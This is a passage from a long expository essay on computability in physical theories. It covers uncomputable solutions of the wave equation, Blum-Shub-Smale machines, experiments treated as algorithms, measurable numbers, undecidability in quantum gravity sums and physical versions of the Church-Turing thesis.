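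3. Run all pairs of a program and an input in parallel, and let n_j be the position, in the fixed list of pairs, of the jth pair to halt.
4. Multiply the jth wiggle by 1/3 to the power n_j, and let q be the sum of all these wiggles.

A program can compute q. To find q to within 0.001, the program waits until 80 pairs have halted and adds up their wiggles. Each remaining wiggle is at most 0.15/81 high before the multiplication in step 4, and the multipliers add up to at most 1/2, so leaving out the remaining wiggles changes q by less than 0.001. But the slope of q at r = 1 is the sum of the multipliers, which is K. If the first pair on the list is the 10¹⁷th to halt, it adds less than 10⁻¹⁸ to the height of q anywhere, but 1/3 to the slope at r = 1.

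Now let the wave start with height q(r) at distance r from the origin. The disturbance fills a shell around the origin, and part of it travels inwards. Since q(1) = 0, the height at the origin at time 1 is 0 + 1 × K = K. This height is not computable, even though the starting data, the place and the time all are.

Pour-El and Zhong (1997) proved in *The Wave Equation with Computable Initial Data Whose Unique Solution Is Nowhere Computable* that a wave can be uncomputable near every point of a region of space and time. Boche and Pohl (2022) showed in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* that a program cannot reliably warn its users when a result is uncomputable. This can be seen by multiplying q by a computable number λ between 0 and 1, which makes the height at the origin λK. That height is computable only if λ is 0. If some program halted on starting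 data precisely when the resulting height was computable, one could run it alongside a program that halts once it has confirmed that λ is above 0. Whichever halted would reveal whether λ was 0, but no program can decide this for every computable λ. Boche and Pohl also ruled out a program that halts precisely when the height is not computable.

The prediction claim therefore fails for the wave equation with this starting state. The derivation claim still holds, as it did for the invented law that puts a particle at K metres. Physicists use the wave equation every day, unlike that law, but the starting state is as contrived as the law was.

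### What the program knows about the starting state

Pour-El and Richards later found a general explanation, which they call the First Main Theorem. It concerns linear operators, which turn one function into another and preserve sums and multiples. Solving the wave equation up to time 1 is such an operator, turning the starting heights into the later ones. An operator is bounded if the size of its output is never more than a fixed multiple of the size of its input. According to *The First Main Theorem and Its Applications* (2017), a chapter of a book first published in 1989, the rough rule is that bounded operators preserve computability and unbounded ones do not. The exact theorem also requires that the operator be closed, as the basic operators of physics are, and that a program can compute its effect on a suitable set of simple functions.

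The wave operator is unbounded if one measures functions by their greatest height. The jth wiggle is at most 0.15/j high at the start but produces a height of 1 at the origin, so the ratio of the later height to the starting height grows without limit as j increases. The heat operator is bounded, because the greatest temperature never rises as heat spreads. *The Structure of Computability in Analysis and Physical Theory* explains that, by the theorem, heat therefore always spreads computably from a computable start. With the theorem, there is no need to build the halting problem into each equation, since the standard mathematics of an equation already establishes whether its operator is bounded.

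The same chapter reports a mixed result about eigenvalues, which in quantum mechanics are the possible results of a measurement. Under mild conditions each eigenvalue is a computable number, but in general no program can list them all as a computable sequence. For such a theory the prediction claim holds for each eigenvalue individually, but each may need its own program.

The wave operator becomes bounded if one measures a wave by its energy, which depends on the squares of its slopes and of its rate of change, added up over all space. Energy does not change as the wave travels, so starting data that are computable in this norm lead to a wave that is also computable in it. The jth wiggle in the construction is steep only within a shell of width 1/j, so its energy approaches zero as j grows. A program can therefore approximate the starting data as closely as one likes in both energy and height,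 and by the theorem it can approximate the wave at time 1 as closely as one likes in energy. This does not make K, the height at the origin, computable, because an error with very little energy can be tall in a very small region.

A program can, however, compute the average height over a ball of any given rational radius around the origin. This average is the height the wave would have at the origin if one first replaced f at each point by its average over a ball of that radius. A program can compute the slopes of the averaged function, because they depend only on the values of f on the surface of each ball. As the balls shrink, the averages converge to K, but no program can compute how small a ball has to be for a given accuracy. A microphone also responds to an average over a region, so an uncomputable height at one point need not make its reading uncomputable.

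Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong gave the best-known reply to Pour-El and Richards in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (1999) and in a further paper in 2002. They supply the program with the slopes of f as well as its heights. One can write Kirchhoff's formula as the average, over the sphere of radius t, of

f + t × (the outward slope of f),

and a program that receives both functions can calculate this without differentiating anything. Wave propagation is then computable, although the program gets heights and slopes and returns only heights. Weihrauch and Zhong also proved that it is computable on Sobolev spaces, in which the norm includes the derivatives of a function.

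The two results are consistent because the f in the construction is computable if a program only has to supply its heights, but not if the program must also supply its slopes. *Comparing representations for function spaces in computable analysis* (2015) describes the later theorem as resolving the puzzle "if one chooses the correct function spaces". The theorem does resolve whether the wave equation itself creates something uncomputable. It doesn't, because the uncomputable part was already in the slopes. But someone can still write down a rule for the heights of f, and the theory's prediction for that f is still K.

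Smoother starting data would remove the problem. Suppose the second derivative of q never exceeds some number M in size. Then (q(r + h) − q(r))/h differs from the slope at r by at most M × h/2, so a program can compute the slope by choosing a small enough h. Nobody has to know M, because some whole number is large enough and a program that uses it exists. The height at a computable point can therefore be uncomputable only if the starting data lack continuous second derivatives. The wave equation relates second derivatives, so a wave with such starting data satisfies it only in a generalised sense. Similarly, *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems* (2013) proves that waves in a bounded region are computable when the derivatives have a uniform bound and the boundary conditions are suitable.

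This limits the 1981 result considerably, but physicists cannot rule out rough functions. In the equations for shock waves, a very smooth, computable initial state can develop sudden jumps. *Determinism, Mechanism, and Effective Computability* notes that the positions and sizes of these jumps need not be computable. If they are not, the wave is not computable even when approximations are judged by their average error.

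### Whether an experimenter could use the wave

Another reply is that nobody could produce the starting state. Air consists of molecules, so a wiggle narrower than an atom has no meaning in air. If the shell has a radius of one metre, only about the first ten billion wiggles are wider than an atom. Without the others, the height at the origin would be a finite sum of powers of 1/3, which is rational and therefore computable. Ziegler treats this as a criticism of the theory that air is continuous, and the theorem about that theory still holds. That seems right for the prediction claim. The objection is much stronger against the world claim, because the theorem gives no reason to think that any real sound wave does something uncomputable.

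Even if space were filled with a perfectly continuous medium, it would be hard to build a computer from the wave. Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, considers three attempts:

- **Producing the starting state exactly.** The state has to meet infinitely many conditions, and measurements can guarantee only finitely many of them.
- **Producing better and better approximations to the heights.** The results at time 1 need not converge. An error of 0.001 in the starting heights could be a full-sized copy of the 150th wiggle, which would change the height at the origin by 1.
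- **Controlling the slopes as well.** The results would now converge to the right value, but the experimenter would have to know which slopes to produce, and no program can supply them.

If an experimenter produced only the first m wiggles, the height at the origin would be the mth lower bound on K, which a program can find without any wave. In the same post, Weihrauch reports that Zhong had proved the Schrödinger equation computable for a single quantum particle, so such a particle seems to offer no way round these difficulties.

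Ziegler gives a related example, a solid comb with infinitely many teeth, each narrower than the last. The nth tooth is missing if the nth program never halts. Classical mechanics permits such an object, and probing it with a wedge would solve the halting problem. But nobody could make the comb without already having the solution, so Ziegler argues that a claim about what a physical theory can compute should cover only objects constructible within the theory. The comb is also a weaker example than the wave, because its starting state is uncomputable.

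A more general objection from the continuum has the same problem. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so if particles have positions with infinitely many digits, almost all their positions are uncomputable too. Svozil (2018) points out in *Undecidability everywhere?* that a chaotic system reveals these digits one after another. One example is a point on a circle whose angle doubles every second. If the starting angle is written in binary as a fraction of a full turn, the half of the circle in which the point lies after n seconds reveals digit n + 1. For almost every starting angle, no program can print this sequence of observations.

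But doubling an angle is computable. Given the starting angle to n + 10 binary digits, a program can find the angle after n seconds to within a thousandth of a turn. The uncomputable digits were in the starting state, and the law only made them visible. The objection therefore does not show that the law is uncomputable. If physical quantities really have infinitely many digits, however, it does count against a version of the world claim which says that a program with no input could print the world's whole history. Svozil notes that nobody knows whether the classical continuum is the right description.

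### Machines that handle exact real numbers

All of this belongs to computable analysis, in which a program receives only approximations to real numbers. In 1989 Lenore Blum, who had earlier described physical laws as algorithms, proposed a different model of computation with Michael Shub and Stephen Smale. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine, or BSS machine, stores exact real numbers. In one step it can add, subtract, multiply or divide two of them, or test whether one is greater than or equal to another. Its program is finite and may contain a finite number of real constants.

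Such a machine can compute the step function with a single test, so it can do something that is impossible in computable analysis. On the other hand, it cannot compute the square root of every positive number exactly. Suppose it could:

1. For a given x, the machine performs finitely many operations and tests, so its output is p(x)/q(x), where p and q are polynomials that depend only on the results of the tests.
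2. There are only as many finite series of test results as whole numbers, but there are more positive real numbers than whole numbers. Infinitely many inputs must therefore produce the same series, and so the same p and q.
3. For all those inputs, p(x)² = x × q(x)². Two polynomials that agree at infinitely many points are identical.
4. But p² has an even degree, and x × q² has an odd degree, so they cannot be identical.

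A BSS machine can still approximate a square root to any specified accuracy. The constants a machine may use cause a deeper disagreement. A machine with K as a constant can solve the halting problem by reading off the terms of K one by one with exact tests. If any real number may be a constant, every real number is computable, and the prediction claim becomes trivial for a single quantity. If only rational constants are allowed, a machine without input can output only rational numbers, so even π is not exactly computable.

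| Task | Computable analysis | BSS machines |
|---|---|---|
| Square a number | Yes | Yes |
| Test whether a number is exactly 0 | No | Yes |
| Compute a step function | No | Yes |
| Compute the square root of any positive number | Yes | Only approximately |
| Compute K | No | Yes, if K may be a constant |

Different definitions of computability give the same class of functions on the whole numbers, which is part of the evidence for the Church-Turing thesis. For real numbers they do not, so there is no single class of functions that a "Turing-equivalent" language for continuous physics would have to compute. *Determinism, Mechanism, and Effective Computability* accepts the original thesis without reservation but finds its extension to real numbers less convincing, because Grzegorczyk's definition is only one of several possible generalisations. Agreement is possible in a more limited sense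 within computable analysis. According to *The Structure of Computability in Analysis and Physical Theory*, once one has chosen a space of functions and a norm, there is under general conditions only one reasonable notion of computability for that space. Even then, definitions that are equivalent for computability may not be equivalent for computing speed, as Bacho and colleagues show for functions whose squares have a finite integral, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

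Computable analysis suits the derivation claim better than the BSS model does. Turing's person with pencil and paper can write down intervals with rational endpoints but cannot write down an arbitrary real number, or check whether two real numbers agree in every digit. Boche and Pohl set BSS machines aside for a similar reason, because digital hardware cannot hold exact real numbers. The BSS model is useful for studying numerical methods when rounding errors don't matter, but its basic steps are not steps of an effective method.

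A claim that a continuous theory is computable is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what the program receives, what it must return, and how to measure the error. If a program receives only the starting heights of a wave, it cannot always compute the later height at a point, but it can compute the average height over a small ball. If it also receives the slopes, it can compute the height at the point.

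## Experiments as step-by-step procedures, and a quantum gravity sum that may have no algorithm

A written laboratory protocol specifies which samples the experimenters may use, what they must report, and how accurate the report must be. Pérez Castillo (2026) argues in *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions* that an experiment with a fixed protocol is therefore a kind of algorithm and that, given one further assumption, it computes a function.

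### Solubility and the bridge principle

The argument grew out of a lunch at which a chemist asked whether "the solubility function" exists. Chemists routinely measure how much of a substance dissolves in a liquid, but the result depends on the liquid, the temperature, the pressure, how they prepare the sample, and when they decide the mixture has settled. The chemist couldn't see what the function's inputs were.

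Pérez Castillo proposes fixing all of this in advance. The input is then a finite description of an admissible sample. The experimenters carry out the protocol under the stated conditions, obtain a raw record, and use a reporting rule to turn it into a finite report, such as a number with an uncertainty. A stopping rule determines when a run is complete. A sample that never satisfies this rule is outside the function's domain, like an input on which a program never halts. A protocol with a different solvent may give a different function, and showing that two protocols measure the same quantity requires calibration and comparison between laboratories.

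To get from the protocol to a program, Pérez Castillo assumes a bridge principle that for every fixed, finitely specified and reproducible laboratory protocol, there is a Turing machine that gives the same report on every admissible input for which the protocol ends with a valid report. If the protocol also has an accuracy setting, and a program can work out which setting meets any requested error bound, the quantity is computable in the sense of computable analysis. When repeated runs give different reports, the principle requires a program that uses random bits to produce reports with the same probabilities as the protocol.

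The chemist's question doesn't really depend on the principle, because a procedure that always returns the same report for the same input defines a function, whether or not a program can compute that function. The principle adds only that the function is computable.

The original Church-Turing thesis does not support this addition, which is a separate empirical assumption. An effective method uses only pencil and paper, while a protocol includes steps such as dissolving a sample and reading a scale. Turing's analysis covers the technician's work of following instructions, recording readings and calculating with them, but not what the scale will show. Pérez Castillo accepts this and presents the principle as a restricted physical Church-Turing thesis, which a reproducible experiment could refute by producing results that no Turing machine can compute.

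The principle assumes very little about ordinary laboratories. If a protocol accepts only sample descriptions of up to 1,000 characters, it has finitely many inputs, and a program can contain a table of all the reports. The principle has content only if the number of possible inputs is unlimited, for instance because the experimenters can raise the accuracy without limit, and no real experiment meets that condition.

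The version for random results assumes more, because it can fail even for a single input. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of exactly K, the uncomputable number from the halting problem. If a program could imitate the coin, one could run it on all possible series of random bits and add up the probabilities of the series that lead to heads, which would give lower bounds on K. The series that lead to tails would give upper bounds in the same way. The bounds would converge on K and make it computable, so no program can imitate the coin. But no finite number of tosses could distinguish this coin from one with a nearby rational probability.

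### Programs that consult an apparatus

Experiments of unlimited accuracy exist only in theory, but it is possible to work out exactly what they would add to a computer's abilities. In *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms*, Beggs, Costa and Tucker (2009) replace the technician with a Turing machine that uses the apparatus as an oracle, an outside source of answers. The machine writes a question on a special tape, pauses while the experiment runs, and then continues with the result.

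In their main example, the machine measures an unknown mass between 0 and 1 kilogram. It fires a test particle of known mass at the unknown one at about 1 metre per second. If the test particle is heavier it continues forwards, and if it is lighter it bounces back. Flags one metre away on either side show which has happened. For a test mass m and an unknown mass μ, Newtonian mechanics gives the test particle a speed of |m − μ|/(m + μ) after the collision. The machine starts with a test mass of 1/2 and keeps halving the interval in which the unknown mass must lie. If the unknown mass is 0.3, the first four collisions go as follows:

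| Test mass (kg) | Direction | Time to reach the flag | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Forwards | 4 seconds | μ is below 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Backwards | 11 seconds | μ is above 0.25 |
| 0.375 | Forwards | 9 seconds | μ is below 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Forwards | 49 seconds | μ is below 0.3125 |

Each collision gives one binary digit of the mass, but the closer the two masses are, the longer the wait. Measuring the mass to within 2⁻ⁿ takes time on the order of 2ⁿ. If the masses are exactly equal, the test particle stops and never reaches a flag.

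The apparatus adds computing power if the digits of the unknown mass contain information that no program could produce. For example, if they encode which programs halt, a machine that reads them can solve the halting problem, though very slowly. Beggs and colleagues ask what such a machine can do in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the input's length. Each digit takes about twice as long to read as the one before, so the number of digits the machine can read in that time grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

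Even so, the machine can solve some undecidable problems. For example, let a string of symbols represent the question of whether program k halts, where k is the number of binary digits in the string's length. A string of a million symbols then represents the question for program 20. Beggs and colleagues use three binary places of the mass for each digit of information, which keeps the mass at a safe distance from every test mass. The machine must therefore read about 60 places, which takes time of the order of 2⁶⁰, or roughly a million cubed.

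The machine keeps this power even if it can set the test mass only to within a fixed error. It fires the same nominal mass many times and estimates the unknown mass from how often the particle goes each way. The proof assumes that the errors are spread evenly over a known range. An unknown bias in the errors would shift the estimate, and more collisions would not correct it.

The advantage disappears when nothing in the apparatus is uncomputable. *An Analogue-Digital Church-Turing Thesis* (Beggs, Costa and colleagues, 2014) describes a balance that compares test masses with a mass of exactly 1/2. If the machine can count out its own waiting times, the balance doesn't expand what it can solve in polynomial time, because the machine can calculate every result itself. If an uncomputable timetable sets the waiting times, the timetable supplies uncomputable information and the extra power returns.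 Suppose the timetable allows 2k + 1 units of time for the kth question if the answer is yes, and 2k if it is no. The machine chooses a test mass that needs slightly more than 2k units, so it gets a signal before time runs out only if the answer is yes.

The same paper conjectures that no device combining a computer with measurements can do more in polynomial time than a machine that uses random bits and reads a logarithmic number of digits from a fixed infinite string. The conjecture is based on the experiments examined up to then, in all of which the measurement time grew exponentially with the number of digits. The limit depends on how long each digit takes to read. Whyman (2016), in *Physical Computation, P/poly and P/log*, describes error-free systems in which a machine can test whether a stored number is below 1/2, double it, drop the whole part and repeat. Each digit takes the same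 time, so the machine can read far more digits in polynomial time.

Putting an algorithm in charge of the experiment also limits what can be measured. A mass whose binary digits include a very long run of 0s or 1s is extremely close to one of the test masses, so its collision with that test mass takes a very long time. Beggs and colleagues let the runs grow like the busy beaver function. The value of this function at k is the largest output of any halting Turing machine with k states, and it eventually outgrows every computable function. If the machine must set its waiting times by a computable rule, the rule eventually allows too little time, and the machine obtains only finitely many digits. These masses are rare, since a randomly chosen mass is measurable with probability 1. A machine with no time limit would get all their digits too, but nobody could say in advance how long each digit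 would take.

An obvious objection is that matter consists of atoms, so no body has a mass with infinitely many meaningful digits. *Three forms of physical measurement and their computability* (Beggs, Costa and Tucker, 2014) replies that a Turing machine is just as unrealistic, because it needs an unlimited tape. That reply defends idealised experiments in general, but the two idealisations differ in that a Turing machine's tape starts blank except for a finite input, while the mass contains infinite information before the experiment begins. The theorems show how fast a machine could extract that information, but they give no reason to think that such a mass exists.

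### Measurable numbers

In their paper, first published in 1986, Geroch and Hartle had already excluded objects that contain the answer before the experiment begins. They call a number w measurable if a finite set of instructions lets a technician, given plenty of unprepared raw materials and any permitted error ε, perform an experiment that yields a rational number within ε of w. For example, π is measurable because the technician can turn a metal disk on a lathe, measure its circumference and diameter, and divide the first by the second, taking more care when ε is smaller. The lathe is allowed because the technician could build one from raw materials.

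The ratio of two metal rods' lengths does not count as measurable just because the calibrated rods are on the table. Somebody could have cut them to any ratio, so if such rods were allowed, every number would be measurable. Supplying them is like supplying a computer with the answer already in its memory. The ratio of the Earth's mass to the Moon's is excluded for the same reason, but the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's is allowed, since a technician can find protons and electrons in any raw material. The same restriction applies to units, so a second can be defined by the vibrations of caesium atoms but not as a fraction of the solar day, which depends on one particular planet. The instructions also cannot tell the technician to set a dial to K, because nobody can do that merely by following instructions.

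Whether a number is measurable depends on a theory, because no finite series of experiments can show that the readings would go on converging as ε shrinks. For π, the convergence follows from the theory of continuous solids in Euclidean space, which is not true of real disks.

Every computable number is measurable, because the technician can follow instructions to build a computer and run the right program. Whether every measurable number is computable depends on the theory, and the question makes sense only for numbers whose values the theory specifies. The fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of the electromagnetic force, is measurable from the wavelengths of certain photons. But quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, does not specify its value, which has to be found by experiment, so there is no mathematically defined number to test for computability.

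For a typical theory, Geroch and Hartle take a system whose single variable x changes according to

dx/dt = 5(x² − t²) sin(xt).

If the technician can set the starting value and measure x at a later time as accurately as required, the measurable numbers are the values x takes at computable times from computable starting values. They are all computable, because a program can solve the equation numerically. If K replaced 5, some of them would not be computable. Geroch and Hartle suggest that the measurable numbers of all the familiar theories are computable, provided the theories specify them.

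The wave that reaches the height K does not seem to refute this suggestion. The wave equation determines K, but K does not appear to be measurable by following any set of instructions, given the difficulties Weihrauch described in producing the starting state.

### An average over all four-dimensional shapes

Quantum gravity, the still unfinished quantum theory of space and time, may be different. In one approach, physicists calculate the average value of a quantity A by considering every possible four-dimensional geometry G of a closed universe:

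average of A = (sum of A(G) × e^(−I(G))) / (sum of e^(−I(G))).

Here I(G) is the action, a number that determines each geometry's weight. The sums cover different manifolds as well as different distances. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. In two dimensions, the surfaces of a ball and a ring are different manifolds because neither can be stretched into the other.

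Nobody has given these sums a complete mathematical definition. Geroch and Hartle consider a proposal that builds each geometry from four-dimensional simplices, the counterparts of triangles:

1. Choose a number n of corner points and list every way to join them into simplices.
2. Remove the assemblies that are not manifolds. A program can probably do this in four dimensions.
3. Remove duplicates, so that only one assembly represents each manifold.
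4. For each remaining assembly, integrate over all permissible lengths of the edges.
5. Add up the results and divide, to get an average for n points. Then let n grow without limit.

The third step is the problem, because no program can decide whether two given assemblies are the same manifold. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Markov proved this in 1958. In *The world problem*, van Meter explains the proof by turning the halting problem into a problem about shapes.

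The first stage encodes the Turing machine's tape and state as a string of symbols. Each instruction becomes an equation between short strings, so each step of the machine replaces part of the string with something equal to it. A few more equations reduce the string to one fixed string if the machine halts. From these equations one constructs a group, a system of symbols in which every symbol has an inverse that cancels it. The group is trivial, meaning that every string cancels to nothing, exactly when the machine halts.

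The second stage turns the group into a manifold. One starts with a four-dimensional sphere and attaches a handle for each symbol of the group, so that a loop through the handles spells out a string. For each equation, one cuts out a region along its loop and glues in a piece that lets the loop shrink to a point. If the machine halts, all loops can shrink, and the result is the same as a certain standard manifold. If the machine never halts, some loop cannot shrink, and the two manifolds differ. A program that recognised duplicates would therefore solve the halting problem.

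The difficulty is one-sided, like that of K. A program that tries every series of elementary changes will eventually turn one assembly into the other if they are the same manifold, but will run forever if they are not. For any single n, the list of duplicates is finite, so some program contains the right list, even if nobody knows which program it is. If a program can also do the integrals, each average for n points is computable. But there may be no single program that works for every n, and without one the limit may be uncomputable.

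Geroch and Hartle stop short of claiming that it is, and they give several reasons for caution:

- One way of calculating the averages fails, but another may succeed, as it did for their number M.
- The limit may be computable even if the averages leading up to it are not.
- The final theory may count duplicates separately, or not sum over different manifolds at all.
- The numbers that experimenters can measure may turn out to be quite different from these averages.
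- Quantum gravity may have little to do with sums over simplices.

The fourth reason seems especially important. The averages describe an entire universe, and nobody has said how a technician with raw materials would measure such an average.

Later work has found more uncomputability in such sums but has not settled the matter. In *Noncomputability Arising In Dynamical Triangulation Model Of Four-Dimensional Quantum Gravity*, Nabutovsky and Ben-Av showed that the problem remains even when the sum covers only the ways of building a single manifold from simplices. They used a manifold for which no program can decide whether an arbitrary assembly of simplices forms it. No program can compute, for every N, how many ways there are to build this manifold from at most N simplices. A program that could do so could also decide whether a given assembly forms the manifold, by making elementary changes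 to a known assembly until it had found that number of assemblies and then checking whether the given one was among them. In one limiting case of the physical model, the sum equals this number.

Physicists usually estimate such sums by making random elementary changes to an assembly and averaging over the assemblies they reach. For an unrecognisable manifold, the number of changes needed to get from one assembly to another grows faster than any computable function of their size, so a simulation may never reach some of them. Most simulations used the four-dimensional sphere, and when *Absence of barriers in dynamical triangulation* appeared in 1994, nobody knew whether a program could recognise it. *Recent progress in the theory of random surfaces and simplicial quantum gravity*, a review from the same year, suggests that the sphere may be recognisable or that the unreachable assemblies may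 make up a negligible share. In the second case, the uncomputable part might hardly affect the physical averages.

Others have tried to restrict the sum to better-behaved manifolds. For example, two numbers are enough to classify the manifolds that meet a technical condition called spin and in which every loop can shrink to a point. But *Generalized Sums over Histories for Quantum Gravity II. Simplicial Conifolds* points out that no program can decide whether an arbitrary manifold belongs to this class. Van Meter reports another proposal, in which a program checks for duplicates with a weaker test. This test leaves infinitely many duplicates in the sum, and it is unclear what the result would then mean.

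The sum is a serious candidate for an uncomputable prediction, but none of this work proves that the full average is uncomputable. *Dominant Topologies in Euclidean Quantum Gravity* repeats the warning that an uncomputable expression can stand for a computable number.

### Computability as a condition on theories

Geroch and Hartle think it would be "merely an inconvenience" if physicists accepted a theory with measurable but uncomputable numbers. Each gain in accuracy would need new ideas, but the theory would still make definite predictions. This seems too optimistic, because beyond some accuracy, as with K, the new ideas would have to be new mathematical axioms.

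Physicists might disagree about which axioms to accept, and a failed prediction could then count against either the theory or the new axiom. Geroch and Hartle write that predictions would always be available in principle. This is true only in the sense that the theory fixes the number, because the number can't be derived from the theory's accepted principles.

Testing would be harder too. Suppose the number resembles K, so that a program can approximate it from below. If the measured value is too low, the program's lower bounds will eventually exceed it and refute the theory, but there may be no such refutation if the value is too high. Kelly and Schulte's contrived theory avoids this problem because each of its observations comes with information that lets a program check it, unlike the digits of a measured number.

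In other respects "inconvenience" may be too strong. Experiments have limited accuracy, and for any fixed accuracy there is a program that prints a good enough value. Physicists might find all the digits they ever needed before reaching digits that the axioms cannot settle. A computable theory can be worse in practice if the only known program for its predictions would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Pérez Castillo similarly cautions, in discussing experiments, that a computable function can still be very hard to evaluate.

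Geroch and Hartle leave open whether physicists should require theories to have computable predictions. They note that this would be a clearer criterion than elegance, because it is more a matter of fact than of taste. But it can be hard to apply, because one formulation of a theory may offer no algorithm while an equivalent one does, and establishing which numbers are measurable may take a difficult proof. They expect physicists to settle the issue through experience with particular theories, as they did with other criteria.

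It seems a mistake to require computability before such experience. The Church-Turing thesis implies that people could not derive all the predictions of an uncomputable theory by rule, but the theory could still be true. Pérez Castillo's bridge principle would exclude it if the principle covered experiments of unlimited accuracy, because the technician's instructions would be a protocol for an uncomputable number. But the principle is an empirical assumption, and a well-confirmed uncomputable theory would be evidence against it. It is more reasonable to prefer a computable theory over an uncomputable one when both fit the data equally well, since anyone can work out what the computable one predicts.

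## Whether the world itself is computable: radioactive decay and a computer near a black hole

Pérez Castillo's bridge principle covers only reproducible laboratory protocols. Other writers have made the fully general world claim that everything in nature is computable. This claim is hard to state exactly because Turing defined computability for operations on symbols, and a falling stone has no symbols attached to it. Several exact versions have appeared since the 1960s, and they make quite different assumptions about nature.

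### Attempts at an exact statement

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made an early attempt to describe the physical world as computable in 1962. As Szudzik reconstructs it, Rosen supposed that one can number the possible states of any physical system 0, 1, 2 and so on. On this view, a program can compute from a state's number what every measurement would show and, for any whole number t, what the state will be after t units of time. Recording measurements as whole numbers loses nothing, since a metre stick gives a whole number of its smallest divisions. But Rosen also assumed that states do not form a continuous range and that each has only one possible future. The computer pioneers Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin tried to rebuild physics in this way from grids of cells that change step by step, and Stephen Wolfram tried using networks. Szudzik wrote in 2012 that none of these attempts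 had fully succeeded.

In 1974 Georg Kreisel dropped the assumption of discreteness. A theory passes his test if a single program can take approximations to the data and compute every real number that the theory lets us observe. Szudzik (2010), in *The Computable Universe Hypothesis*, points out that some harmless models fail this test. Suppose the Earth moves round the Sun in a circle at constant speed, and its angle goes from 0 to 360 degrees each year. At the end of the year the angle drops from nearly 360 to 0, although the Earth's motion is continuous. A program that receives only approximations to the time cannot compute the angle at that moment, for the same reason that it cannot compute a step function. The difficulty disappears if the program may report a range that passes through 0, such as 356.4 to 39.6 degrees. A theory can therefore fail Kreisel's test merely because of the choice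 of coordinates.

In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, considered machines with separate parts, a minimum size for the parts, and an upper limit on how fast one part can affect another. Each part's next state then depends only on a limited neighbourhood with finitely many possible arrangements, so a finite table can describe how the part changes. Gandy proved that such a machine can compute only what a Turing machine can, even if all its parts work at once. The argument resembles Turing's analysis of a person who can take in only a few squares at a time. It does not cover Newtonian gravity, which acts instantly over any distance, or machines whose parts vary continuously.

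The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that some universal computer, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. It did not have to be a Turing machine, and his search for a suitable computer led him to define the universal quantum computer. Quantum computers seem to be much faster than ordinary ones at some tasks, but they compute no additional functions. Wolfram made a similar claim about ordinary computers in the same year. Such claims depend heavily on what "simulate" means. A computer can only approximate the weather, for example, and whether it can approximate a system accurately enough to be useful depends on the system.

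Szudzik's own proposal, the computable universe hypothesis, is that the states of the universe can be numbered so that a program can recognise which numbers represent states and compute every observable quantity from them. Because the hypothesis treats time as another observable quantity, it contains no law of motion and does not require determinism. In *Semantics of Computable Physical Models*, Szudzik (2020) restates it as the hypothesis that the results of any measuring operation form a recursively enumerable set. A measuring operation is an effective method that may also include instructions for interacting with the world. For example, an experimenter might count the baryons and antibaryons (protons, neutrons and their heavier relatives, and the corresponding antiparticles) that come out of a collision between two protons. The count is always even, by a conservation law that no experiment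 has contradicted, and a program can list the positive even numbers.

This hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because if every whole number is a possible result, a program that lists all the whole numbers satisfies it without predicting anything. Szudzik regards the hypothesis as open, and avoids calling it a physical form of the Church-Turing thesis so that nobody confuses the two.

Gualtiero Piccinini divides claims of this kind into bold and modest ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), and Copeland and Shagrir draw a similar distinction. Bold versions of the physical Church-Turing thesis concern every physical process, while modest versions hold only that a Turing machine can compute any function that people can use a physical system to compute. A system is usable in this sense only if people can build it, choose its input, read its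 output without error and repeat the run. It must also not break down before it finishes, and there must be a rule, stated independently of the system, for which output is right.

Piccinini considers the bold versions too easy to refute. Uncomputable digits in a particle's position would refute them, although there is no reason to think that anyone could use those digits to solve a problem.

### From the world claim to the Church-Turing thesis

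A sufficiently strong version of the world claim implies the Church-Turing thesis. Szudzik's derivation, with the last step spelled out, runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is an effective method for a function f. A person who carries it out is a physical system.
2. In some states of the universe, one can observe that the person started with the input x and has finished. In every such state, the number on the paper is f(x).
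3. By the computable universe hypothesis, a program can go through the states one by one and compute what one would observe in each.
4. To find f(x), the program searches for a state in which the input is x and the person has finished, and prints the number on the paper.

The argument idealises both the universe and the person. A finite universe has no room for every possible input, and real people make mistakes, so in some states the number on the paper is wrong. But Turing's analysis idealises the person in the same way.

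The Church-Turing thesis could be true even if the world claim were false. A box that could determine whether any given program halts would refute the world claim but not the thesis, because using the box is not a step in an effective method.

Deutsch argued that the Church-Turing thesis rests on his physical principle, which is a stronger claim than the derivation supports. Timpson rejects this claim in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, arguing that physics determines which states a machine can pass through, but only mathematics determines whether a series of states amounts to a computation, and of what. Timpson seems right about the grounds for the thesis. People accepted it because of Turing's analysis of calculation, and they would have no reason to give it up if some exotic physical process turned out to be uncomputable.

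### Radioactive decay

Rosen could not describe radioactive decay within his own hypothesis, because quantum mechanics does not determine when an atom decays. Szudzik's hypothesis can accommodate it. In Szudzik's example, an experimenter puts one atom of nitrogen-13 in a detector. Nitrogen-13 has a half-life of about ten minutes, so an atom that has not yet decayed has a probability of 1/2 of decaying in the next ten minutes. After each half-life, the detector shows 1 if the atom has decayed and 0 if it has not. Every reading after the first 1 is also 1.

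Each state in the model consists of a time, the readings so far and an extra label that no measurement reveals. The labels are there only to give each series of readings the right number of states. After three half-lives, there are eight states:

| Readings | Number of states | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1/8 |

If all the states at a given time are equally likely, the probabilities agree with the usual theory of decay. They also agree when the experimenter knows part of the history. For example, if the first reading was 0, four states remain, and two of them have the readings 0, 1, 1, so the atom has a 1/2 probability of decaying in the second half-life. A program can list all the states and compute everything observable from them, but it cannot determine which history will occur.

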